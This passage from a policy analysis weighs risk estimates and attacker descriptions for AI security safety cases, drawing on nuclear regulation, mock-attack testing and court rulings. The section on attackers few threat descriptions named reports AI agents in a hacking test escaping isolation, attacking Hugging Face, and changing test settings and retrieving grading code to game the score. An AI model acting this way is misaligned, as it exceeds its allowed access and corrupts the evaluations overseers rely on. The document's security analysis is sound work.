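DHS spent at least $70 million between 2004 and 2011 on more than 20 assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012). The assessments directly informed two of the 12 plans for responding to such attacks. Officials said the assessments had provided background for another seven plans but couldn't document how. Planners didn't use them for the remaining three, and for two of those they didn't know the assessments existed.

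GAO recommended written instructions on when to use the assessments. DHS agreed, but in 2016 it put the work on hold indefinitely. A risk estimate can help with a decision only if someone consults it. A safety case might be more likely to be consulted, because the developer has to make its argument before it acts.

The 2017 version, described in GAO's *Biothreat Awareness*, covered 37 agents and more than 5 billion scenarios, about 600,000 of which were predicted to affect people or the economy. It added models of how terrorists choose between attacks, based on answers from 15 specialists. DHS said it had acted on 12 of the committee's 13 recommendations, but it kept asking specialists how confident they were in their figures instead of accepting single probabilities. GAO didn't check whether the changes solved the problems.

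The assessment was more clearly useful for choosing research. Its laboratory programme updated 62 data points on eight biological hazards, and DHS built a tool that scored gaps in knowledge by how much they affected the risk and how weak the existing data were. Laboratories can measure how long a pathogen survives in the air, but the assessment had no comparable way to improve its estimates of terrorists' intentions.

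### Records of attempts, act by act

Ordinary cybercrime has the best records. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches covered 12,195 confirmed cases, enough to show which methods are common and how they change from year to year. But the report depends on what victims and investigators share, and it has no complete count of failed attempts.

There are also many known cases of insiders stealing data. Employers investigate them, and prosecutors bring some to court. In 2024, for example, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. To estimate the rate of theft, an analyst has to divide the number of cases by the number of people with similar access, then correct for undetected thefts. The result might be right to within a factor of ten, which would be enough to test Anthropic's view that the risk doesn't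 matter much because so few employees can steal its models. Fewer cases of insider sabotage are known, although opponents of the Limerick nuclear plant presented some past incidents to the court.

Biological attacks intended to kill large numbers of people are very rare. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 without killing anyone, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. No terrorist is known to have killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon. If an event hasn't happened in *n* years, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n* a year. Forty years without such an attack would rule out a rate much above one attack in 13 years, but would be consistent with one attack in a million years. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which better AI is a reason to doubt.

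The same calculation is even less informative for frontier model weights. If companies have had models worth stealing for four years (a rough assumption), an absence of thefts would rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, and only if every theft would have become known. In one related incident in 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. The leak shows how quickly weights can spread once many people have them, but it is weak evidence of how often anyone tries to break into a secure server.

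### AI-assisted attacks in 2025 and 2026

AI companies can now see some attempts at misuse directly. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 it reported that a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had used the same tool against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Its September 2026 threat report added cases from the following months.

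These reports give the number of targets per campaign, one of the quantities that Murray and colleagues asked specialists to guess for their December 2025 cyber models, but not the number of campaigns. They cover only the misuse of its own models that Anthropic detects and chooses to publish. A rise in reported cases from one year to the next could mean more attackers, better detection or more customers.

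Companies could estimate how many malicious groups they miss by comparing lists of the groups they detect. Suppose one company detects 20 groups in a year, another detects 15, and 5 groups appear on both lists. The second company caught 5 of the first company's 20, or a quarter. If it catches a quarter of all groups, its 15 are a quarter of about 60. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate would probably be too low, because a group that hides well from one company is likely to hide well from the other. It would still be much better than a count of press releases, but competitors would have to share information about their users.

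### How good are expert estimates?

Where records are missing, analysts ask specialists to estimate the probability. Brown and Cox are pessimistic about these estimates, citing Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts. By their summary, the study found that the experts' probabilities were slightly less useful than random guesses.

They also cite an American military programme for predicting crises, which aimed for 80% accuracy. Its developers found that a crude model could come close by mostly predicting that current conditions would continue. Such a model is usually right but misses the start of every war. Similarly, a forecaster who says each year that nobody will steal a frontier model's weights has been right so far, as far as is publicly known.

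Tetlock's later work is more encouraging. In a tournament that began in 2011, funded by American intelligence agencies, some people consistently forecast world events better than others, and training and teamwork helped. Most of the questions had answers within about a year, so participants could learn from their mistakes, a chance that specialists on biological terrorism almost never get.

In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A test showed that most of the experts were wrong by years about AI progress, but no test can check the 0.3% estimate.

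Estimates can also differ widely, as they did between the human and simulated specialists in Murray and colleagues' ransomware study. But close agreement within a group wouldn't prove it right, because its members may have read the same few reports.

### One question or many

Analysts disagree about whether to ask specialists to estimate the total risk of an attack or to estimate each step separately. Small questions are easier to answer, and separate answers show which step most affects the risk. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* (O'Hagan and colleagues, 2006) cites research in which people gave better estimates when they broke a question into parts, though that research wasn't about AI-assisted attacks.

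The objection is that breaking the question into steps can hide the real disagreement. If specialists agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the analyst has settled that disagreement by choosing the model. Someone asked directly about yearly damage can consider that profitable attacks attract more criminals and that heavy losses make victims improve their defences. A model that multiplies fixed factors leaves out both effects unless the analyst adds them.

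How errors combine also depends on whether they are related. Suppose an estimate has six factors and the specialists are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each. If their errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If the specialists overestimate every factor by that much, the total is more than 11 times too high. Models with many steps therefore work best when different people or data supply each step.

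The two methods could be compared directly on ransomware. One group would estimate the steps, another would estimate the total, and both estimates would be checked against the next year's payments. Until somebody does this, it is sensible to ask for both estimates, because a large gap between them would show that the model left something out or the specialists overlooked something.

### Putting numbers on confidence

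A safety case without an attack rate can still include estimates of how likely its claims are to be true. Barrett and colleagues tried this on the cyber-misuse safety case by Goemans and colleagues. They concluded in 2025 that such estimates are hard to produce, but that the process can improve the case.

One claim in that case is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rests on three smaller claims, to which Barrett and colleagues gave illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If the claims are independent, multiplying these gives 43%. A more cautious method adds up the doubt about each claim (40%, 10% and 20%) and subtracts the total from 100%, which leaves 30%. When they also counted doubts about the reasoning that connects the claims, the result of the cautious method fell below zero, which they treated as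 no confidence.

The 60% is for the claim that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day, so that is the obvious claim to strengthen first. The developer might add a separate source of information, such as reports from other companies' security teams. A reader of the original argument could have noticed the same weakness, but the numbers make it harder to overlook and show how much fixing it would help. Raising the 60% to 90% would lift the product from 43% to 65%.

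Barrett and colleagues sought less subjective probabilities by having 50 copies of a small language model play experts in different fields over up to five rounds of estimates. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than users of the forecasting site Metaculus: its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. Calibration is a limited test, because a forecaster who gives every question the average probability can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

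The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight doubts about the cyber case was justified. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%, although the doubts ranged from executives refusing to shut down a profitable model to attacks that stay secret. The estimates changed little when the researchers repeated the exercise, but consistent answers from the same model are weak evidence that the answers are right.

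Unknown attacks were also a problem for them, because accepting a remaining doubt requires an estimate of its risk, and nobody can estimate the risk of an attack that nobody has imagined. They suggest arguing instead that the system could withstand or recover from an unforeseen attack. Brown and Cox similarly want governments to put less effort into guessing where terrorists will strike and more into infrastructure that keeps working after an attack.

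### When a rough number is enough

An estimate is informative if every value in its plausible range leads to the same decision. The safeguard in the earlier example broke even at 20 attempts a year. An estimate of 30 to 300 attempts would be enough to decide to buy it, despite the tenfold range, but an estimate of 5 to 50 would not.

| Act | Evidence on attempts | What an estimate can settle |
|---|---|---|
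| Common cyber intrusion and fraud | Thousands of known cases a year | Whether a defence is worth its cost, and whether attacks are increasing |
| Theft of data by insiders | Many known cases, few reliable totals | Whether a safety case can reasonably ignore insiders |
| Mass-casualty biological attack | A few failed or small attacks | Whether fairly cheap precautions are worthwhile |
| Theft of frontier model weights | No confirmed case by December 2025 | Very little, beyond a loose upper limit |

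Even the weakly supported figure for biological attacks is enough to settle some decisions. A 0.3% yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 300 expected deaths a year. Suppose a filter costs $10 million a year and removes a tenth of that risk, and a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million. The filter would be worth buying even if the experts' figure were 30 times too high.

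The same figure can't support a claim that releasing a model adds less than 1 in 10 million to the yearly risk of catastrophe. That limit is 30,000 times smaller than the estimate, and experts who might be wrong by a factor of ten can't detect a change that small.

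## Does protection against a fixed threat keep up with real attackers?

A claim that defences would defeat a specified attacker is only as reliable as the description of that attacker, and real attackers change their methods. American nuclear regulators have kept a description of this kind, the design basis threat, for almost fifty years, and their record shows how quickly such a description goes out of date.

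### Revisions from 1977 to 2007

According to *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the NRC issued its first version of the threat in 1977. It covered individuals and groups with hand-held weapons and perhaps some inside information. The NRC promised to keep the threat under review but set no date, and the next revision the court describes came 17 years later.

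Two events in February 1993 prompted that revision. An intruder drove a car through the gate of the Three Mile Island plant and into a building, and terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center. The NRC then added vehicle bombs and attackers who arrive by vehicle to the threat that plants must defend against, and it required plants to install barriers.

| Event | What the NRC did | Delay |
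|---|---|---|
| Truck bomb at the World Trade Center, February 1993 | Rule adding vehicles and vehicle bombs, August 1994 | 17 months |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Orders for more guards and barriers, February 2002 | 5 months |
| The same | Secret orders revising the threat, April 2003 | 19 months |
| The same | Public rule revising the threat, March 2007 | 5½ years |

The NRC revised its threat description after attacks had happened, because it bases the description on what attackers have already done. Public Citizen's *Brief for Petitioners* (2007), filed by a consumer advocacy group that was suing the agency, quotes the NRC's explanation that the threat rests on "actual demonstrated adversary characteristics". This makes the description hard to dismiss as far-fetched, but it will always lag behind an attacker who tries something new. In September 2001 the public rule did not mention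 boats, several groups attacking at once, or attackers willing to die, but the 2007 version includes all three.

The 2003 orders were faster than a rule because the NRC issued them without notice or public comment. Public Citizen sued over that too, and after both sides had filed their arguments, the NRC agreed to follow the normal procedure. Congress then required a new rule in 2005 and listed 12 things the agency had to consider. The NRC published the rule about 19 months later. The public could comment only on a general outline because the details of the attacking force stayed secret.

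Other protections barely changed. In explaining its latest proposal, the NRC (2026) acknowledges that its security rules for intermediate quantities of weapons-usable material date from 1979. Studies after September 2001 found weaknesses that these rules did not address. The agency ordered extra protection for larger and smaller quantities at fuel facilities, but not for intermediate quantities, because only research and test reactors held those at the time. Developers of several new reactor designs now want to use fuel in the intermediate category. The NRC also proposed security rules for an underground waste repository in December 2007 and abandoned them in February 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026).

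### What guards can reasonably be expected to defeat

The NRC left attacks from the air out of the 2007 rule because the rule covers only attackers against whom a private guard force can "reasonably be expected to defend". Public Citizen and a local California group challenged the omission in court, and New York State filed its own petition.

The challengers supported a 2004 proposal from another campaign group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, for plants to prepare for a force at least equal to the 19 hijackers of September 2001. The proposal also included "beamhenge", a shield of steel beams, cables and netting around important buildings to protect them from aircraft.

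Public Citizen's main complaint was that the NRC had asked how large an attack a company's guards could handle, which the group saw as a question about cost. The law requires adequate protection of the public, so Public Citizen argued that the agency should have asked what attack the public needed protection from. The brief also complained that the NRC never explained how it decided what guards could reasonably defeat.

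Two of the three judges sided with the NRC. They compared an airliner to a missile because no attackers would survive the impact for guards to fight. They held that since the NRC had left out air attacks for that reason, it did not have to consider passive defences such as beamhenge in the same rule. The judges accepted that other agencies would prevent most hijackings and that the plants' preparations for fires and explosions would limit the damage from the rest. They found no evidence that cost had determined the standard, and noted that the law allows some risk.

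Judge Sidney Thomas agreed that the standard was a lawful way to divide the work between guards and government, but would have ruled against the NRC on aircraft. The agency relied on its own studies, which it said confirmed that a crash was unlikely to both damage the core and release dangerous amounts of radioactivity, but it had not shown them even to the judges. It had also not mentioned the other studies in the record, which pointed the opposite way. In one of them, Argonne National Laboratory warned in 1982 of "serious damage if not total meltdown". Thomas also asked why plants needed barriers against truck bombs if the NRC would not even consider barriers against aircraft.

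The majority's argument about who should stop an airliner is convincing. Thomas's objection matters more for a safety case, because a reviewer can't assess an argument that relies on hidden evidence and omits the contrary evidence. The court decided only that the NRC had given acceptable reasons, under a legal test that gives the agency a lot of latitude, and did not decide whether the threat was realistic.

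The larger problem with the standard is that its description of the attacker depends on what private guards can defeat. If attackers become too strong for the guards, the NRC can leave those attackers out of the description, and a plant will still meet the standard while the danger grows. Lyman notes that the NRC has never required defences against attacks by jets or drones.

Lyman also cites the official commission on the 2001 attacks, which found that the plotters had considered a nuclear plant near New York and rejected it partly because they wrongly thought the airspace was protected. A safety case for the plant could not have counted on that mistake.

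### How often the mock attackers win

The NRC tests guards with mock attacks at each plant every three years. According to an NRC description of the programme, inspectors first spend a week at the plant studying its defences and writing the scenarios. The plant's owner then receives the detailed plan so that its staff can prepare to run the exercise, and can object to parts it considers unrealistic. The mock attackers arrive two weeks after the inspectors' visit, with laser equipment and blank-firing weapons.

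The guards in this test know that an attack is coming. The industry also manages the two teams of mock attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which lobbies for plant owners, runs one team, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra run the other. NRC inspectors and military special operations advisers supervise both.

Even so, guards have often failed to protect the plants in tests. Lyman reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating and 27 had failed, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. The NRC cancelled the tests that summer, then restored them after David Orrik, who led the programme, filed a formal objection and other staff told the press. Congress made the tests compulsory in 2005. Lyman puts the failure rate since then at about 5% to 10% of plants a year.

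Most of this improvement is probably real, since the NRC made the assumed attacking force larger after 2001. But the agency has also reduced the number of mock attacks it leads at each plant in a three-year cycle, from three to two in about 2014 and to one in January 2026. A plant with weak defences is more likely to get through a single attack than several. If the attacks are independent, the chance of winning them all is:

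| Share of attacks the guards would defeat | One mock attack | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% |

A plant whose guards would lose half of all attacks still has a 50% chance of passing a single test. Pickrell and colleagues used a scoring rule for small numbers of exercises that gives a defence a score of at most 75% after one win.

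The NRC's staff acknowledge that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't find by reading security plans. A reviewer who only reads the safety case for an AI developer's defences would have the same difficulty.

### Y-12 and Doel 4

In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee. They painted slogans and splashed blood on the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department bases Y-12's protection on its own threat description, which assumes far more dangerous attackers. The department's inspector general found that guards had responded badly to alarms and that important security equipment was broken. False alarms were common, and guards who heard hammering on the wall thought it was maintenance work.

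The problem at Y-12 was faulty equipment, not the description of the attacker. A safety case for the site could have assumed a formidable attacker, listed the cameras and alarms that would detect it, and been wrong because some of the cameras did not work. Scheduled exercises are poor at finding such faults because people repair equipment and pay attention when they expect a test.

In August 2014, somebody drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down automatically. Repairs kept the reactor out of service for more than four months and cost over €100 million. Investigators concluded that the act was deliberate and suspected an insider, but they have never publicly identified the person.

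No radioactive material escaped at Doel, and the turbine is not one of the systems that keep a reactor safe. A plant could meet a threat description based on the release of radiation and still suffer this attack. The description determines which harms count as well as which attackers. A safety case that covers only the theft of an AI model's weights has the same limitation, because it could be correct even while an employee secretly corrupts the model's training.

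### What the NRC changed in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its reactor security rules, reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The agency has since started to change how it tests plants and what it requires of them.

The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposes cutting routine security inspections from about 287 hours a year per plant to between 149 and 170. Plant owners could write the detailed attack scenarios themselves, subject to NRC approval. Inspectors would stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", and losing an exercise would no longer be a violation in itself. The staff also planned to stop simulating some tactics that are hard to stage fairly, and to limit how many features of the design basis threat one scenario can combine, using a scoring method that the industry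 would develop.

The staff still wanted the NRC to lead two mock attacks per visit, because one might end quickly or test only a single route. In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated 2 April, the commissioners kept the number at one. They also decided that after the current three-year cycle, the NRC will only observe an exercise that the plant runs itself. The staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028.

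The NRC has serious reasons for the change. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said that owners know their plants better and can make the scenarios more realistic. He argued that without a verdict, both sides will concentrate on learning instead of winning. The staff also think that plant security has matured over two decades. The NRC will still choose the target.

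Lyman calls the commissioners' decision "legally dubious". The 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations and to limit conflicts of interest that could influence them. The NRC's own description of the programme lists three safeguards against such conflicts: independent mock attackers, standard laser equipment, and scenarios that the NRC writes with little input from the plant. According to the NRC, exercises run by the plants have none of these. The agency's lawyers did not object to the staff's proposal, but that proposal kept the NRC in charge of the mock attacks.

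The change also makes it harder to see when security is getting worse. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines. But the NRC will no longer record whether the guards won, and its annual report to Congress will no longer include formal results.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader revision of its security rules, which it expects to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. Plants would still have to protect against the design basis threat, but the proposal would:

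- remove the minimum of ten armed responders;
- let plants rely partly or, with the NRC's approval, entirely on police or other outside forces;
- cut the tactical drills for guards from four a year to two, and require each guard to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year;
- replace the security review that plants must hold every 24 months with reviews at intervals based on risk.

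In the NRC's (2026) announcement of the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". There is a good argument behind this, since rules based on performance could keep up with attackers better than a list of required features. A requirement for ten guards stays the same however much attackers improve, whereas a requirement to defeat the described attacker becomes stricter whenever the NRC strengthens the description. However, performance rules work only if somebody measures the performance, and the NRC is reducing its measurements at the same time.

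The proposal also confirms the main point of Lyman's earlier description of it. A plant could choose a new objective, which would require its defences to keep an attack from causing radiation doses above the limits the NRC uses to approve reactor sites. The limit for a person at the edge of the site is 25 rem, while the NRC estimates that nobody there could have received even 0.1 rem from the accident at Three Mile Island. A plant would be exempt from most of the main security rule if it could show, without relying on guards or operators, that no attack within the design basis threat would exceed the limits. The NRC points out that existing reactors can comply by continuing to prevent serious damage to the core.

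The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposed changes simply aim to save owners money. It objects that police have other duties, may arrive late, and lack the training and equipment to fight modern terrorists. It welcomes one change, stronger protection against theft of reactor fuel in the category whose rules date from 1979.

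The proposed security rule does not yet have legal force. The president's deadline for final rules was 23 November 2026, 18 months after Executive Order 14300 (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). The NRC had finished some other rules by then, including one on data from demonstration reactors (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*) and one on licensing hearings (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). It does not appear to have published a final security rule by early December. The commissioners' decision on mock attacks did not need a new rule and already applies.

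### Attackers that few threat descriptions named

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, which investigated in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved its private grading code.

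Most descriptions of attackers in AI security are about people. RAND's levels for protecting model weights count staff, months and dollars, and it is unclear where 700 copies of a program working at the same time would fit. Motive is an equally poor guide. The MATRA method described earlier begins by discarding attackers who have no credible motive, and before July an analyst at Hugging Face would have had little reason to suspect AI models that another company was testing. Anthropic's policy treats the developer's own model as a possible saboteur, but that helps the developer more than an outside company that the model attacks.

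The NRC explained in 2007 that its rule focuses on what adversaries can do, not on their "identity, sponsorship, or nationality". This is an advantage because such a description could cover a skilled program as well as a skilled person. It would still have to drop the assumption that attackers are few, because anyone with enough computers can run another thousand copies of a program.

The other known cases of unauthorised access from 2025 and 2026 involve people, but they don't fit the usual picture of a thief breaking in to copy the weights:

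- In early 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers, evade the safeguards and resell the access.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer mentioned earlier, of stealing trade secrets. He had used his ordinary access as an employee.
- In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to train their own.

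None of these people needed to take the weights. A company can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the other model's answers, so a safety case about the weights could be right and the developer could still lose much of what it was trying to protect. The resold access matters more for safety, since the buyers could ask for things the model would normally refuse. For a safety case, the group were misusers who looked like legitimate customers.

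### Keeping a threat description up to date

A regulator or developer needs a date for the next review. The NRC made a promise without a deadline in 1977, then went 17 years without a major change. When Congress ordered it to act in 2005, it issued a rule in 19 months. For AI, the interval between reviews has to be much shorter. A developer that publishes a risk report every few months could revise its description of attackers in each one. A safety case could state the date of the description it uses and expire if nobody has reviewed that description within, for example, six months.

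Short intervals are hard to combine with formal rulemaking. An AI regulator could copy the NRC's split between a public rule and restricted details. The rule would require protection against the current threat description, which would be in a separate document that the regulator could update quickly. As the dispute over the 2003 orders shows, outsiders can't easily check a description they haven't seen. Independent reviewers with access to it would help, but the NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, do not fill this role. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), a November notice from the agency places threat assessment and mock attacks outside the committee's reviews.

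Testing also has to be independent of the company under test, and some of it should go beyond the description of the attacker. Testers limited to the listed tools and tactics can show that a defence fails against the described attacker, but they can't discover that the description is out of date. A developer could let a hired team spend part of its time attacking however it likes, without warning the security staff. If a method that isn't in the description succeeds, that would be a reason to add it. Unannounced tests would also be more likely to find faults like the broken cameras at Y-12.

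Some events should force a revision before the next scheduled one, such as an attack on any AI company by a kind of attacker that the description leaves out, a failed security test, or a new model that performs much better on hacking tasks. The last trigger would let a developer act before an attack, whereas the NRC relies on past attacks. These triggers don't require an estimate of the attack rate, but someone has to record test results and report incidents to other companies. Under this rule, the July break-in would have required every developer and model-sharing platform to decide within weeks whether its safety case covered attacks by AI agents.

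## Can compliance be judged without a probability?

Even with an up-to-date description of an attacker, someone has to decide when the defence is good enough. For accidents, an engineer can compare an estimated frequency with a limit. For attacks, the decision has to rest on something else, such as a regulator's expert judgement or a comparison of costs, and people who disagree need a way to challenge it. American courts have dealt with this problem because opponents of nuclear plants have sued the NRC for refusing to study sabotage and terrorism.

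The main lawsuits relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision before making it. The Act does not require the project to be safe, so an agency that has properly examined a danger may still approve the project. Its winning in court therefore does not show that the plant is well protected.

### Eleven acts of sabotage

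Limerick Ecology Action, a citizens' group, brought the lawsuit mentioned earlier over the Limerick plant. The NRC argued that it could leave sabotage out of the plant's environmental statement because analysing it was beyond the state of the art. In 1989 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the agency two to one.

The majority put the burden on the challengers to propose a method the NRC could use. The challengers' main evidence came from Steven Sholly of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who counted at least eleven acts of insider sabotage between 1971 and 1981 and argued that this was enough for a risk assessment. The NRC's licensing boards had already found this evidence too weak even to justify a hearing, and the judges deferred to that finding.

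Those eleven acts give a rate of about one per 50 years of reactor operation, if about 50 reactors were running on average in those years (a rough figure). None of the acts damaged a reactor core, but eleven cases are so few that the chance of core damage could still have been as high as 24% per act, at 95% confidence. Multiplying that chance by the rate of acts gives an upper limit of about one sabotaged core per 200 years of operation. In 1983 the NRC's aim for accidents was less than one large core melt in 10,000 years of operation, so the limit is far too high to be reassuring. The boards had some reason to doubt that Sholly's count amounted to a method, but it did give some basis for measurement, where the NRC had claimed there was "no basis".

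The judges compared the case with an earlier dispute over Three Mile Island, in which residents wanted the NRC to consider the psychological stress of restarting the plant. The agency had said it could not measure stress either, but the residents produced convincing evidence that stress could be measured, and NRC staff admitted that reputable organisations were already doing so. A licensing board then ruled that the agency had to consider it. (The Supreme Court later decided, for other reasons, that the Act did not cover such stress.) The majority wrote in a footnote that merely calling a risk unquantifiable does not excuse an agency from studying it. In practice, though, an agency can use this excuse successfully unless an outsider refutes it, and the outsider usually has much less information than the agency.

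The NRC lost on accidents in the same ruling. The judges ordered it to consider equipment it had refused to consider for limiting a severe accident at Limerick, such as a filtered vent that would release gas from the reactor building while trapping radioactive solids. The NRC therefore had to do more to study a danger it could estimate than one it said it couldn't, which gives an agency little reason to develop better ways of estimating risk.

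Judge Anthony Scirica dissented on sabotage. He thought the NRC had treated "meaningful" as if it meant "quantifiable", and he found no law that lets an agency ignore a risk because it has no number for it. The NRC itself had written in 1983 that where data were scarce, as with sabotage, experts could use scenarios, subjective probabilities or descriptions in words. Scirica also pointed out that the agency had offered no studies to support its claim. Members of its advisory committee had for years urged its staff to attempt a risk assessment of sabotage.

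Scirica's best evidence was that the plant's owner had changed the design during construction because of its analysis of severe accidents, including those that fires and earthquakes might cause. A study of sabotage might also have revealed a badly placed pipe, even if nobody could say how often saboteurs would attack.

The history of accident studies supports Scirica too. Until 1980 the NRC treated severe accidents as too unlikely to examine plant by plant, and courts accepted this. A 1975 study suggested such accidents were more likely than people had thought, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island followed in 1979. Even the majority said it was troubled by the NRC's habit of calling serious risks remote "until experience proves the Commission wrong".

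### Diablo Canyon and the word "unquantifiable"

Seventeen years later, another court reached the opposite conclusion. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to store spent fuel in 140 steel and concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, asked the NRC to study what a terrorist attack on the casks would do. The agency refused, for the same four reasons it had given in the Utah case in 2002. The Ninth Circuit rejected all four in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006).

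| NRC's reason for not studying an attack | Court's answer |
|---|---|
| An attack is too remote from the decision to license a store | The NRC was reviewing its whole security programme because of this danger |
| Nobody can determine the risk | An agency can study methods of attack and their effects without a probability |
| The law doesn't require a worst-case analysis | The group wanted the range of likely effects, not the worst imaginable one |
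| A public process would reveal secrets | The NRC can keep parts of the study secret and still let the public contribute |

The second answer matters most for a safety case. Judge Sidney Thomas wrote that calling the risk unquantifiable "misses the point", because the NRC could still examine which weapons attackers might use, where the casks were vulnerable and how much radiation would escape. It had already done similar work when it set the design basis threat. This is a legal version of the argument for conditional estimates. The court quoted Scirica's dissent in support.

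The court also doubted that the risk was unquantifiable, but its evidence was poor. It cited the government's national terrorism alert system and a commercial index of terrorism in different countries. Neither could show how likely an attack on one fuel store in California was, and Thomas's main argument didn't depend on them.

The ruling was narrow. The judges rejected the group's separate claims under the Atomic Energy Act, which sets the safety standards for nuclear plants. The group had wanted a hearing on the security of the whole Diablo Canyon site, but the court held that a licensing case about fuel casks was the wrong place for it. The court left the NRC free to choose how to study an attack. The agency supplemented its environmental assessment, again found no significant impact, and won when the group challenged the supplement in 2011, so the group obtained an explanation but no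 strengthening of the store.

### Does a licence cause an attack?

The government thought the Ninth Circuit was wrong. In *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, government lawyers argued that an agency need only study effects that its decision would cause fairly directly, and that a terrorist's crime breaks that causal chain. They wrote that buying a valuable watch does not cause its theft. They still advised the justices to wait, because no other appeals court had clearly disagreed yet and it was unclear how much work the ruling would require. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

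Federal agencies then took different approaches. In December 2006 the Department of Energy told its staff that their environmental documents needed to consider deliberate destruction. New Jersey asked the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek reactor before renewing the plant's licence. The NRC refused again in 2007, "notwithstanding" the Ninth Circuit's decision.

New Jersey sued, and in March 2009 the court that had decided Limerick upheld the refusal. Ten days later, in *Recent Court of Appeals Decision in New Jersey Dep't of Environmental Protection*, Bauser (2009), a lawyer for the Nuclear Energy Institute, sent the opinion to the NRC's judges in another dispute. There the institute was objecting to a study of terrorism already included in the environmental statement for the proposed Yucca Mountain waste repository.

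The judges in the New Jersey case gave two reasons and said either was enough on its own. The first was that renewing a licence is not a close enough cause of an attack. The second was that the NRC had already considered the effects of an attack. Its 1996 environmental statement covering all licence renewals concluded that damage from sabotage would be no worse than damage from a severe accident inside the plant, and New Jersey had offered no evidence against this.

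The two appeals courts disagree about causes, but the second reason in the New Jersey case is closer to the Ninth Circuit's view than it first appears, because it relies on a finding about what would follow an attack and uses no probability. The 1996 statement also made a weaker claim, that the threat of sabotage "cannot be accurately quantified" and, in the same passage, that the risk was small. As in the Limerick statement, a finding about consequences can't support the claim that the risk was small.

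*NEPA and terrorism*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, criticises the court's reasoning about causes. The court relied on principles for deciding who should pay for past harm, but an environmental study considers harm that could happen in the future. The NRC can't control terrorists, but it decides whether a plant operates and under what conditions, which affects where terrorists might strike and how much damage they could do. The post adds that a short explanation would be enough if the risk is insignificant. This seems right, and a short explanation would also have cost the NRC less than years of litigation.

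### The environmental cases after 2025

Recent changes favour the agencies. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The justices held that the agency approving the railway did not have to study the effects of more drilling and refining elsewhere. They also told lower courts to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail.

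The case did not involve terrorism or settle the disagreement between the appeals courts. An attack on a reactor also differs from a refinery in another state, because the radiation would come from the plant the NRC had licensed. But the Ninth Circuit gave the NRC little deference in 2006 because it treated the dispute as a question of law. A court today would probably be more willing to accept a brief reason for leaving attacks out. It would not have to accept a reason that makes no sense, so Thomas's point about the word "unquantifiable" could survive.

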